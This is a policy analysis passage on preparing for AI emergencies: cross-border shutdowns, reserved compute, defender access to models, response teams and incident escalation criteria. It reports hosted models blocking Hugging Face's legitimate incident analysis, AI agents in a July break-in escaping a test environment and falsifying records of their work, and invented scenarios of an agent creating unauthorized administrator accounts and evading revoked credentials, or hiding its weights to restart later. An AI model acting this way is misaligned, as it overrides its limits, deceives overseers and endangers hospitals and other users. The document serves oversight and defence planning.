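The American export order of June 2026 showed how dependent countries already are, because it cut allied governments off from models they were using to find flaws in critical systems. That summer, Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country which relies on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Any arrangement for lending models would have to exempt borrowers from such orders, or at least give them notice.

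Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that in July Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after the hosted models it first tried had blocked its requests. No government had arranged this help. Nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, which makes it a dependable reserve in a crisis but also means that it cannot be recalled if it turns out to be dangerous.

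### Why a shutdown order stops at the border

Under international law, a state may not enforce its orders on another state's territory without permission, a rule an international court confirmed in the 1927 *Lotus* case. The United States can tell an American company to stop its servers in Ireland, because it can punish the company at home. It has no such power over a Chinese company's servers in Shanghai, and can only ask the Chinese government to act.

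Ordinary legal requests between governments often take months. The receiving government also needs authority under its own law to carry them out, and because of the gaps in British and Chinese law, even a willing government might be unable to comply in time.

Criminal investigators have found ways to shorten the wait. Members of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime must keep a contact point open around the clock for urgent requests. Under an agreement that took effect in 2022, British and American investigators can send orders for data directly to companies in the other country. Allies could make a similar agreement for short AI shutdowns, perhaps of 72 hours, and let the company's own government cancel the order. Such an agreement would be much harder to reach with China, which has not joined the Budapest Convention and would have to trust evidence that American officials might want to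 keep secret.

### Proposals for an international body

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). They modelled it on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 to watch for threats to the financial system and coordinate national authorities. The new board would do the same for disruptions caused by AI. The Financial Stability Board has kept regulators from the main economies, including the United States and China, talking to each other, but it has no money to lend and its decisions do not bind its members. A similar board for AI could pass on warnings and prepare joint plans, but it could not shut down a model or supply a hospital.

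In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) proposes giving an international body much more power. This body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Regulators would monitor risks from AI, raise an alarm if the risks passed an acceptable level, and then halt development or withdraw models. The proposal was first written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain.

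This would solve the border problem if every important country joined, because one organisation would run all the most dangerous systems. But the plan caps everyone else's training at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and no government with a leading AI industry seems likely to accept that soon. The plan would also concentrate the risk. If the consortium's own system went wrong, the people running the emergency response would be judging their own work, and no rival would have a comparable system to use in defence. The consortium also fits Tucker's principles poorly, because no single electorate could remove its officials or change its mandate.

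Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* starts with national authorities. Company staff, outside testers or officials who find a danger would report it to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would rank the reports and pass each one to one of four groups of defenders, who would deal respectively with cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft and sabotage. Each group would have instructions ready for immediate steps, such as isolating a network, and would be independent of the company that sent the report. Other countries would set up their own clearinghouses and use the same reporting form, much as national bank supervisors apply the standards of the Basel Committee.

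The scheme also sets out in advance which systems need the strictest controls. It scores the damage a model could do as C × A × R, where C is the effective computing power used to train it, and A and R are its autonomy and reach, each rated from 0 to 1. A model with C of 100, A of 0.8 and R of 0.5 scores 40. A second measure counts the hours that experts have spent testing the model, with less weight for testers who lack independence or full access. A thousand hours would count as 200 if the testers were fully independent outsiders limited to the public interface, and as 500 if they were company staff with full access and an independence weight of 0.5. With these placeholder access weights, outside testing counts for little unless the company opens its systems.

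The July incident exposes a weakness in the first score. OpenAI's research model was inside a test environment, so its reach would have looked close to zero. Mehta would set a minimum score for powerful models and recalculate it when their reach changes, but OpenAI took more than 11 days to discover that its agents had reached the internet. The clearinghouse looks more useful, because it might have connected Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's alerts. But it would begin as a voluntary pilot, and the two American agencies Mehta suggests for the job have no power to demand reports.

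Chatham House, a policy institute in London, recommends drafting agreements before a crisis so they are ready to sign when one comes. It cites as a precedent the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. American officials had a full draft years before enough governments were willing to agree. For AI, governments would settle the main obligations and wording in advance, leave some parts to be adapted to the crisis, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement. They would also agree on "red lines" that trigger specific steps, such as sharing reports of an AI-designed biological weapon. For immediate help, Chatham House favours response teams from allied countries' AI safety institutes, which already do joint research.

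A draft saves the time governments would spend on wording, but they may still have to ratify it. That delay mattered less for the Kigali agreement, because the gases it covered did their damage over decades. For a crisis measured in hours, the provisions on warnings and short shutdowns would have to be in force already, like the permanent swap lines. Only the more contentious provisions, such as long restrictions on a country's developers, could remain in draft until needed. Governments on both sides would also have to draft the agreements together. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization that China had proposed, while the United States was building its own partnerships around AI supply chains. If each group prepares agreements only for its own members, neither will have one ready when a dangerous system is running in the other's territory.

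## Reserved compute and access to models

An agency that allocates computing power in an emergency needs to have some available. Recipients also need a suitable model that they are allowed to run, a requirement that is easier to overlook.

### What emergency compute would be for

Searching for software flaws would probably use the most chips. Thousands of machines can each examine a different program, but the work requires a model that is good at hacking.

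Analysing an attack takes much less computing power but has to start quickly. Responders need a model that won't refuse to process logs full of malicious commands and stolen passwords, and a place to run it without exposing the passwords to anyone else.

A failed service needs a replacement for as long as the outage lasts, which might be weeks. The reserve would have to hold a copy of the model or a substitute that customers had already tested. If an official ordered the shutdown, the machines that ran the withdrawn model would be free, and the substitute could run on them after they were checked for tampering. If a fire destroyed the data centre, the reserve would also have to supply the machines.

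Testing a suspect model requires its weights, machines with no outside connection, and people who know what to look for. The developer may be the only one with the weights, so the agency would have to agree with the developer beforehand on how investigators could get them.

### The COVID-19 consortium

The closest precedent for pooling computers in an emergency is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. According to the group's own history, *The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (2022), IBM and other supercomputing specialists began discussing the idea on 11 March 2020. The White House science office joined on 17 March, and the public announcement came on 22 March. Researchers submitted the first proposal on 24 March, and the first project started on 26 March.

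The members did this without formal legal agreements. Each accepted a short statement of intent to provide computers and experts free of charge, at its own risk and without liability to the others. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported that they had 16 systems at the launch, with about 34,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Within several months the group had 43 members and more than 50,000 GPUs, and its computers could perform over 600 million billion calculations a second (600 petaflops).

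Two committees handled each request. Scientists first judged its merit, and the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DOE provides more detail on COVID-19 supercomputing consortium* quotes the application portal's emphasis on public health benefit and rapid results. Representatives of the computer owners then matched approved projects to suitable machines. Paul Dabbar, a senior US energy official, told the data centre magazine DCD that the scientific review generally took about three days, compared with about three months for a typical grant. Getting an account on the chosen machine took another day or two.

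The consortium could move this fast largely because it borrowed an application system from the National Science Foundation that already handled almost 2,000 requests a year. That would still be too slow for many AI emergencies. If an intruder's reach doubled every six hours, as in the earlier example, one compromised machine would become 4,096 during a three-day review.

The consortium supported more than 115 projects, which had produced over 70 publications, datasets and other products by the end of 2021. According to its history, the immediate effect on the pandemic was mixed. Projects involving patients, which could have helped soonest, did worse than basic research on the virus, for reasons that more chips would not have fixed. The groups running the patient projects often had little experience with supercomputers, could not easily get patient data, and had weak links to the doctors and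 officials fighting the disease.

The lack of legal agreements also limited the consortium to supporting open work that researchers would publish, which excluded some companies developing treatments. The same restriction would rule out most uses of an AI reserve, since nobody should publish a hospital's attack logs or a list of flaws that attackers can still exploit.

### A blueprint for a permanent reserve

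The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) was a White House plan to make the arrangement permanent. It was modeled on the Merchant Marine and the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, civilian ships and aircraft that the US military can call on in a crisis. Government laboratories, universities and companies would likewise promise computers and specialists in advance.

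A permanent office would write the criteria for starting and ending an activation, sign agreements with members and hold at least one exercise a year. A separate federal body would approve activations and the rules for sharing out the machines. The council put the cost at $2 million a year for the office and another $2 million for software to connect the members' systems.

The computers themselves would cost more. The government might pay a laboratory to buy extra capacity, which the laboratory could use for its ordinary work. In return, the laboratory would hand over a much larger share of the whole system in an emergency. The council estimated that the extra capacity should be about 20 per cent. It wanted to avoid delaying other research, as the consortium had done by taking away machines and staff.

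The government set up a pilot office, but *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) described the reserve as "not yet an operational entity." The report covers a discussion exercise in August 2024, in which twenty experts, mostly from government, worked through scenarios involving a gas leak in Chesapeake Bay and a volcanic eruption in Washington State. They did not settle how serious a crisis should be before the reserve acted, or whether the reserve should only support research or also help with immediate tasks such as planning evacuations.

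The participants thought specialists could solve the technical problems fairly quickly. They worried more about legal authority, because an agency might need months to get permission to share its resources, even during a crisis. The latest item on the pilot office's page at NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, is a workshop in March 2025.

The consortium had no permanent powers but started work within days in 2020, while the planned reserve was not operating three years after its blueprint. The comparison is a little unfair, because the consortium had the urgency of a pandemic and people willing to work around the rules. But the reserve's office and software would have cost only $4 million a year, which suggests that money was not the only obstacle. A reserve for AI emergencies might be easier to agree on if it had a narrower purpose and if the law creating it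 also let agencies share machines and data.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, was closer to an AI backstop. It gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had proved very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because attackers could have used it too. The early access let eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software search their own systems first. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

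The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives results for more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. Security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic staff, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 serious. Anthropic had by then told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75 of them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

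*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, by the prominent security writer Schneier, objects that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust figures without the details behind them. Timing partly explains the lack of fixes, since many of the reports were less than 90 days old, the usual period before a flaw becomes public. Keeping unpatched flaws secret also protects users. But Garrity (2026), who tracked the project from outside, found that Anthropic did not update its public ledger of flaws between 22 May and about the start of September. A backstop that uses public money would need an independent auditor who could see the full list.

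The low number of patches also supports the earlier conclusion that skilled people are scarcer than chips. Companies repairing their own code did not have to wait for volunteers and went faster, using another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another $35 million in credits in August, partly to automate patching flaws as well as finding them.

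Project Glasswing got help to defenders before a crisis, but Anthropic chose who received it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 members, provided they met its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Ten days later, the government's export order cut off even vetted users from the newer Mythos 5 for two weeks. A hospital could not have relied on this arrangement in an emergency.

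### Why the models refused Hugging Face

To have AI agents analyse the log of the July break-in, Hugging Face had to submit real attack commands and malicious code. It first tried hosted models, which run on their developers' servers. Hugging Face says these models blocked the requests because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the blocked work included incident response and analysis of malicious software.

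Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and the passwords in it on the company's systems. It now advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident.

Unlike some companies, a small hospital lacks its own AI servers and staff who know how to use them, so a public reserve should keep a capable open-weight model installed on secure machines and ready to examine attack data. The agency running the reserve would also have to check the model for hidden faults and replace it as better ones appeared.

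Defenders can also arrange to use hosted models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes one such programme, which already existed in May. OpenAI added Hugging Face to it after the break-in (OpenAI, 2026). Because Hugging Face has not named the models that refused, outsiders cannot tell whether earlier membership would have prevented the refusals.

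### Deciding who is eligible

Anthropic's equivalent, the *Cyber Verification Program*, shows why defenders should apply for access before they are attacked. It has had three levels of access since October 2026, and the lowest covers incident response and malware analysis. Anthropic aims to decide applications for that level in two days. The July attackers were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two days, so a company that applied at the start of a similar attack might not get an answer until the attack was ending.

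Approval alone might not be enough for a defender to use the model. An applicant must already have certain security controls, and on most products an administrator has to switch the access on. Customers who use Mythos through another cloud company wait about five more business days. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work, so an approved defender should test the model on realistic attack data before depending on it.

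The published levels improve on lobbying, and they resemble a standing facility, whose terms and eligible users are fixed before a crisis. But Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A company needs some power like this to stop abuse. If a public backstop depended on the programme, however, the contract should guarantee a quick appeal and substitute access to any member that lost access during an attack.

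### The case for keeping the safeguards

Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against the AI companies' safeguards that blocked it. A request to explain how a piece of malicious code works may come from a victim or from someone who wants to improve the code. If a provider dropped its safeguards for anyone who claimed to be under attack, attackers would make the same claim.

The best reply is that attackers can already use open models with no restrictions, so safeguards on hosted models mainly slow down defenders. This reply is strongest if open models are almost as good as hosted ones. If hosted models are much better, removing their safeguards would give attackers a real advantage. July's incident does not settle this, because OpenAI had reduced its agents' usual protections for the test.

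Checking identities in advance avoids much of this dilemma, because a power company can prove who it is before a crisis and most criminals cannot. The central bank gains the same advantage by examining collateral before a borrower needs cash. Stolen accounts remain a risk, which is a good reason for Anthropic's rules on passwords and access keys.

Anthropic also argues that a model is less dangerous if users cannot instruct it directly and receive only a particular result, such as a patch or an alert. A provider could build a tool that accepts an attack log and returns a timeline and a list of stolen passwords. Defenders could then use it with much lighter checks. They would still have to send their data to the provider, so some would prefer a model on their own machines or the reserve's.

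### How many chips would a reserve need?

A large search might need tens of thousands of GPUs. Suppose, for illustration, that responders want to search 10,000 code bases, each the source code of one program, within 72 hours, and that each search takes 500 GPU-hours. The whole job takes 5 million GPU-hours. A GPU that does useful work 80 per cent of the time supplies 57.6 hours over the three days, so the responders need about 87,000 GPUs. The COVID-19 consortium had just over 50,000, and those were older and slower.

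If a GPU costs $2 an hour, keeping 87,000 of them idle costs about $1.5 billion a year. Renting them only for the three days of a search would cost about $12.5 million, or about 1/120 as much. A contract could instead give the government the right to take the chips over from other users. If that right costs a tenth of the rent, the government would pay about $150 million a year, plus the ordinary rent whenever it uses the chips.

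Project Glasswing provides better figures for two of these assumptions, the number of code bases and the deadline. Anthropic searched only about 1,000 open-source projects in the first few months of Glasswing. About 62 per cent of the flaws that people checked proved serious, so those projects probably contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws, or about four each. At that rate, a three-day search of 10,000 code bases would reveal around 39,000 serious flaws. Maintainers who need two weeks for a patch could not keep up, so spreading the search over two weeks would lose little.

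| Search | GPUs needed | Yearly cost if idle | Yearly cost of a right to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 code bases in 72 hours | 87,000 | $1.5 billion | $150 million |
| 1,000 code bases in 72 hours | 8,700 | $150 million | $15 million |
| 10,000 code bases in two weeks | 18,600 | $330 million | $33 million |

The price of a GPU-hour and the 500 hours for each search are guesses, and the costs rise in proportion to both. Before signing contracts, an agency should measure how long searches take on a few dozen real programs of different sizes.

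A longer deadline would be a mistake if attackers were already exploiting a particular flaw, because every user would need to know within hours whether they were affected. But looking for one known flaw should take much less work than looking for every unknown one, so the agency could run that search first on the same chips and do the full search later.

### Idle chips, contracts or requisition

The government could keep its own chips, buy rights over chips that others own, or take those chips by law in an emergency. The costs below are for the 72-hour search, and the times are rough judgements.

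| | Idle stock | Contract to take over capacity | Requisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $1.5 billion | $150 million | Little beforehand; compensation afterwards |
| Time to start | Minutes | Hours, if everyone has rehearsed | Days with clear legal authority, perhaps months without it |
| When everyone wants chips | Reliable up to the amount held | Depends on penalties and on what else the provider has promised | Could secure a large supply, but by taking it from other users |

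Idle chips are dependable but lose value as newer ones appear. They can be used for research that stops the moment an emergency begins, and the blueprint's arrangement with laboratories is a version of this. Suppose the government paid for 20 per cent more capacity and could claim half of each enlarged system in an emergency. It would have to buy about 29,000 GPUs to be able to claim 87,000, which would cost roughly $500 million a year. This would cost much more than the takeover contract, but researchers could use the extra chips in ordinary times.

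The contract price of a tenth of the normal rent, or $1,752 a year for each GPU, looks adequate for interrupting work that can wait. If the government takes over the GPU once a year for 72 hours, the provider also receives the normal rent of $144 for that time. It could then use the $1,752 to pay the displaced customer about 12 times what that customer would have spent. This might appeal to someone training a model, who can save a copy and resume three days later. Compensation would not help a hospital in the middle of treating patients, so the contract should exempt such work.

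The provider may be tempted to break its promise when chips are scarce. If other buyers offered $20 an hour during a crisis, the provider could earn almost $1,300 more per GPU over the three days by refusing the government. The penalty for refusing would have to exceed that gain. A stronger protection would be a technical arrangement, tested in advance, that lets the agency claim the machines without waiting for the provider's staff.

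A provider could also sell rights over the same chips to a government, a bank and a hospital group, expecting that they would never all need them at once. Like Diamond's bank, it could not keep all its promises if they did. Regulators could require providers to report how much capacity they have promised, and the agency could spread its contracts among several companies. Neither measure would create more chips if the whole economy needed them, so the contracts should also state which customers must give up capacity first.

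Requisition avoids most of the cost of holding compute in reserve, and owners cannot refuse to sell. Participants in Cohen and Patel's exercise listed the Defense Production Act among the laws that might apply. But officials would first have to find suitable chips and move other people's work off them, perhaps while owners argued over compensation. They might also seize machines that another defender was about to use. The emergency currency of 1914 worked within days because Congress had already written the terms, and a requisition law would need similar preparation.

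A sensible reserve would probably combine all three. The government might keep 2,000 GPUs ready for immediate analysis, at about $35 million a year. The outside investigators of July's break-in used about $400,000 in computing credits, enough to rent that many GPUs for about four days at the assumed price. Contracts for another 16,600 GPUs, enough for the two-week search, would cost about $29 million a year. The total of $64 million is less than half the price of takeover rights for the 72-hour search. The government could still requisition chips if a crisis outlasted the contracts or needed more chips than they covered.

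## Response teams and drills

Reserved chips and models help in an emergency only if people know how to use them. Computer security has had standing response teams since 1988, when a student lost control of a program he had written.

### The Morris worm and the first response team

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. He apparently meant it to spread quietly, but it infected the same machines so many times that they became too slow to use. By a common estimate, it reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected.

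Volunteers at Berkeley, MIT and other universities analyzed the worm and had fixes within about a day, but they had no agreed way of reaching everyone else. Many administrators had disconnected their machines for protection, which also cut them off from the emails that explained the fix. A friend of Morris posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm on the first night, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late to help.

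Later that month the Pentagon's research agency paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which anyone could call at any hour. Other countries and companies copied the idea, and their teams still work together. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* notes that in July 2026 American, British and Dutch agencies and Japan's CERT coordination centre issued joint guidance on disclosing software flaws.

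The original team had no power to give orders and rarely needed it, because the people who ran infected computers wanted the fix. Like the original team, an AI response team would need a known telephone number. It would also need a way to communicate that does not depend on the affected network. It might face a developer that does not want to stop, so it would need quick access to someone who can issue an order.

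### The first hour, day and week

| Time | What the team must do |
|---|---|
| First hour | Confirm that the alarm is real; find out which system is involved and who can stop it; get it paused or slowed; copy the logs to somewhere the system cannot reach; warn the likeliest victims |
| First day | Look for other copies; work out whether the cause is a fault, an attacker or a system resisting control; move essential services to substitutes; claim reserved compute; tell other countries |
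| First week | Check that the threat has gone; restore services in stages; seek a longer order if necessary; begin a review |

The team should copy the logs in the first hour because some of the agents in the July break-in falsified records of their own work. Finding the cause can wait a little longer, but the team needs to know it before deciding how to end the emergency, since a quick restart is suitable after an accident but not when a system is resisting.

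Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 affects at most one data centre. Class 1 restricts networks or groups of data centres, and Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as the power supply, which could itself endanger billions of people. A response team could handle Class 0 with the developer's help but would need to involve ministers in Class 1. It should probably never have the power to order Class 2.

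He wants automatic circuit-breakers to disconnect a system by default if the breakers themselves fail. This is sensible for a research cluster, but for a model that helps run an intensive care unit, the default should be to switch to the substitute, since disconnection alone could kill someone.

Responders could easily underestimate the work of the first week. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI system that hides pieces of its weights on people's phones and computers, with a small program that follows the news and restarts the system once the restrictions end. As a precaution, he proposes bringing machines back in a "safe mode" for diagnosis before reconnecting them fully. The scenario is speculative, but the precaution is a small burden compared with a second emergency.

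### Who staffs the team

A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week. If each person is on duty for 32 hours a week, after allowing for leave and training, the post needs just over five people. A core team with six posts (a duty officer, an AI engineer, a network specialist, a lawyer, someone who knows the hospitals and utilities, and a communications officer) therefore needs about 32 people. The lawyer could be on call at home, but somebody has to be awake to read alerts, and three of OpenAI's alerts came at weekends.

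The core team would be too small for a large incident, and most of the people who could reinforce it work elsewhere. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that the US government has small, overstretched groups of AI specialists, while companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security. Keeping hundreds of these researchers on the public payroll would cost too much, and their knowledge would soon go out of date.

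Borrowing specialists during a crisis is slow. Even the government's faster hiring routes usually take three to six months, and a top-level security clearance can take more than a year. One scheme for borrowing staff excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. Many specialists are not US citizens and so cannot get a clearance. Others own shares in AI companies, which could create a conflict of interest.

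The institute's most ambitious remedy is a reserve corps of specialists who have already passed these checks, train together, and have the same kind of job protection as military reservists. It also suggests contracts that keep experts on retainer. The reserve would need many more members than it expects to call up. If a crisis needs 20 outsiders and each has a 60 per cent chance of being free, a list of 45 will almost always be enough. But the institute warns that employers may refuse to release people whose skills they suddenly need themselves. In a crisis that affects every AI company, very few of the 45 might be available.

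A developer's own engineers will usually understand its model best, so the response team should have them present to explain it. The engineers should not decide whether the model stays on.

### What exists for AI

The US *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 has a short section on incident response. It asks the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to work with industry on adding AI to the standards and equipment of existing response teams. It also asks CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to revise its response playbooks. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington policy institute CNAS, calls the plan a "high-level blueprint" that leaves open who has the authority to carry it out.

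The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's order of 2 June, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would keep them from duplicating one another's searches, check the flaws they found, and coordinate repairs. Participation is voluntary. The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including advanced models where appropriate.

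The result, Gold Eagle, opened in July. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes what appears to be the same body as a coordination group. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury, and engineers from government and industry rank the flaws and help fix them. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of the original CERT, helped build the system that receives reports.

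The White House (2026) promised that its Gold Eagle initiative would bring patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". Experts who spoke to Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought such promises overblown but saw some use in a body that tells organisations what to patch first. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not direct companies to make them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). It also relied on a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information that was due to expire in September, and a senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law was not renewed.

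Gold Eagle's job is to handle software flaws, whoever finds them. It opened the day after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents, but the June order would not have made it responsible for finding out whose agents they were.

In October the president announced another body, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which later agreed the accord's deadlines with the AI companies. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its heads. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump had not said what powers it would have. CISA has no visible role in the task force, according to Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, although the AI Kill Switch Act would rely on CISA to carry out much of the law.

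| Body | Main work | Whom it can order to act |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Checking and ranking software flaws | Nobody |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinating the federal government's dealings with AI companies and others | Nobody, as announced |
| CISA | Defending civilian government networks | Civilian federal agencies |
| CAISI | Testing models, mostly by agreement with developers | Nobody |
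| UK AI Security Institute | Testing models and advising ministers | Nobody |
| EU AI Office | Supervising general-purpose models | Providers on the EU market, through the European Commission's powers |

In an emergency, only the EU AI Office could do more than advise an AI company. According to Zhang and colleagues, the EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Both deadlines fall well after the first hour. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on emergency preparedness, adds that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan specifies what should happen when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

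CNAS proposes making CAISI the federal lead on AI risks and funding it properly. It calls these risks "a public problem in private hands" because the government has the duty to protect the country while the companies have most of the expertise. That is a good reason to give CAISI more staff. It is less clear that CAISI should also command an emergency response. Developers now voluntarily let it test their models, and they might become more guarded if it also had that role.

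China has a more complete written plan. Zhang and colleagues describe guidelines from September 2025 that sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the work of handling them into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The guidelines are not binding, and most of China's binding rules deal with content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes. But regulators can move quickly. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, became popular in early 2026, they soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies over data security concerns.

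### Deciding when to call the team

Somani and colleagues found that the industry's published safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a risk. They recommend that developers write clear escalation rules, and that governments protect employees who report dangers, because early warnings now depend heavily on developers' own tests.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) offer a scheme for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Assessors work through eight criteria to reach one of three results: "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer help) or "discard".

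| Criterion | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help to cause the incident? | If not, discard |
| 2 | Do existing rules exclude it, as some do for military uses? | If so, discard |
| 3 | Did AI assist with a weapon of mass destruction, did weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | If so, escalate at once, even if nobody has come to harm |
| 4 | Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? | If so, assess them together |
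| 5 | What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? | A high level counts towards escalation |
| 6 | Does containing it require several countries to cooperate? | Escalate if the harm is also at Level 4 or 5 |
| 7 | Has permanent damage in one country affected others? | Adds to the case for escalation |
| 8 | Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere? | Alert |

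Criterion 3 is the scheme's main advantage over current law. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly make developers report only after harm has occurred. But a developer may detect the theft of its weights without learning what the thief does with them. World Health Organization rules avoid this problem by making countries report even a single case of smallpox.

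The researchers tried the scheme on ten incidents, mostly real, and got five escalations, two alerts and three discards. It worked best on sudden, serious events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. The results for gradual harms are less convincing. Two cases, involving sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, were escalated although neither reached Level 4 in any single category of harm, so the decisions must have depended partly on the assessors' judgement.

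The scheme also excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That may be right for an international body with limited time. But if AI might be involved, a national response team should assume on the first day that it is, until the team knows more.

### An invented case

Suppose a company in Dublin has built an AI agent that maintains computers for 300 hospitals in Ireland and the Netherlands. At six on a Friday evening, an engineer notices that the agent has created administrator accounts at 40 of the hospitals without being asked to. It pauses when she tells it to, and no patient has been harmed.

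The agent clearly caused the incident, and no exclusion applies. Criterion 3 does not apply yet because the agent still obeys. Last month another company reported similar accounts created by an agent that uses the same model, so criterion 4 groups the two incidents. The harm is far below Level 4, but the incident is a near miss that probably affects other customers of the model, so it leads to an alert.

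The company lets the agent resume because hospitals need some urgent updates. At nine o'clock the engineer sees the agent changing settings it has no permission to touch, and cancels its credentials. The agent continues through one of the accounts it created. The developer has now lost control, so the case goes straight to escalation under criterion 3.

SB 53, if it applied, might not require a report even then. Its thresholds for catastrophic harm are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues identify one provision that does not depend on harm, which covers a model that uses deception to escape its developer's controls. The company's lawyers could take the weekend to decide whether the extra accounts were deceptive.

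DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, sets lower thresholds, including more than 10 per cent of users affected, two or more member states affected, and more than 24 hours of disruption. If hospitals had similar rules, the case would have crossed two of these thresholds at six o'clock, including the one for users, since 40 hospitals are 13 per cent of the company's customers.

The best chance to prevent the emergency was also at six o'clock, when the agent still followed instructions. For a national team, an alert should therefore mean keeping the agent paused until someone has explained the accounts and having a person install the urgent updates, as well as sharing information. After nine, the team would start with a Class 0 response by isolating the company's servers, and would need Class 1 powers if it found copies in other data centres.

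### Why Silicon Valley Bank could not borrow in time

A team with good rules can still fail if nobody has tested its equipment. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, had access to an emergency lender but could not borrow from it quickly enough.

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and wanted to raise new capital. Its depositors were mostly technology companies and their investors, who talked to one another. They withdrew $42 billion the next day, leaving the bank almost $1 billion overdrawn, and queued requests for another $100 billion on 10 March. Together these were more than four-fifths of its deposits. The Californian regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

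The Federal Reserve lends to banks through the discount window, a standing facility, but only against collateral it has already received and valued. Silicon Valley Bank had pledged little in advance. A custody bank and a Federal Home Loan Bank, a lender that banks use in ordinary times, held other securities and had to release and transfer them before the Federal Reserve could lend against them. The Federal Reserve's review, published in April 2023, found that Silicon Valley Bank had not run test transactions and could not move the collateral fast enough.

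A rehearsed loan would probably not have saved the bank. At the end of 2022, its largest group of bonds was listed in its accounts at about $91 billion but had a market value of only about $76 billion, less than the withdrawals queued for 10 March alone. Still, borrowing might have kept the bank open until the weekend, giving the authorities two days to arrange a sale or an orderly closure.

The review also found that the bank had failed its own tests of whether it could survive a run. The bank responded partly by changing the assumptions behind the tests.

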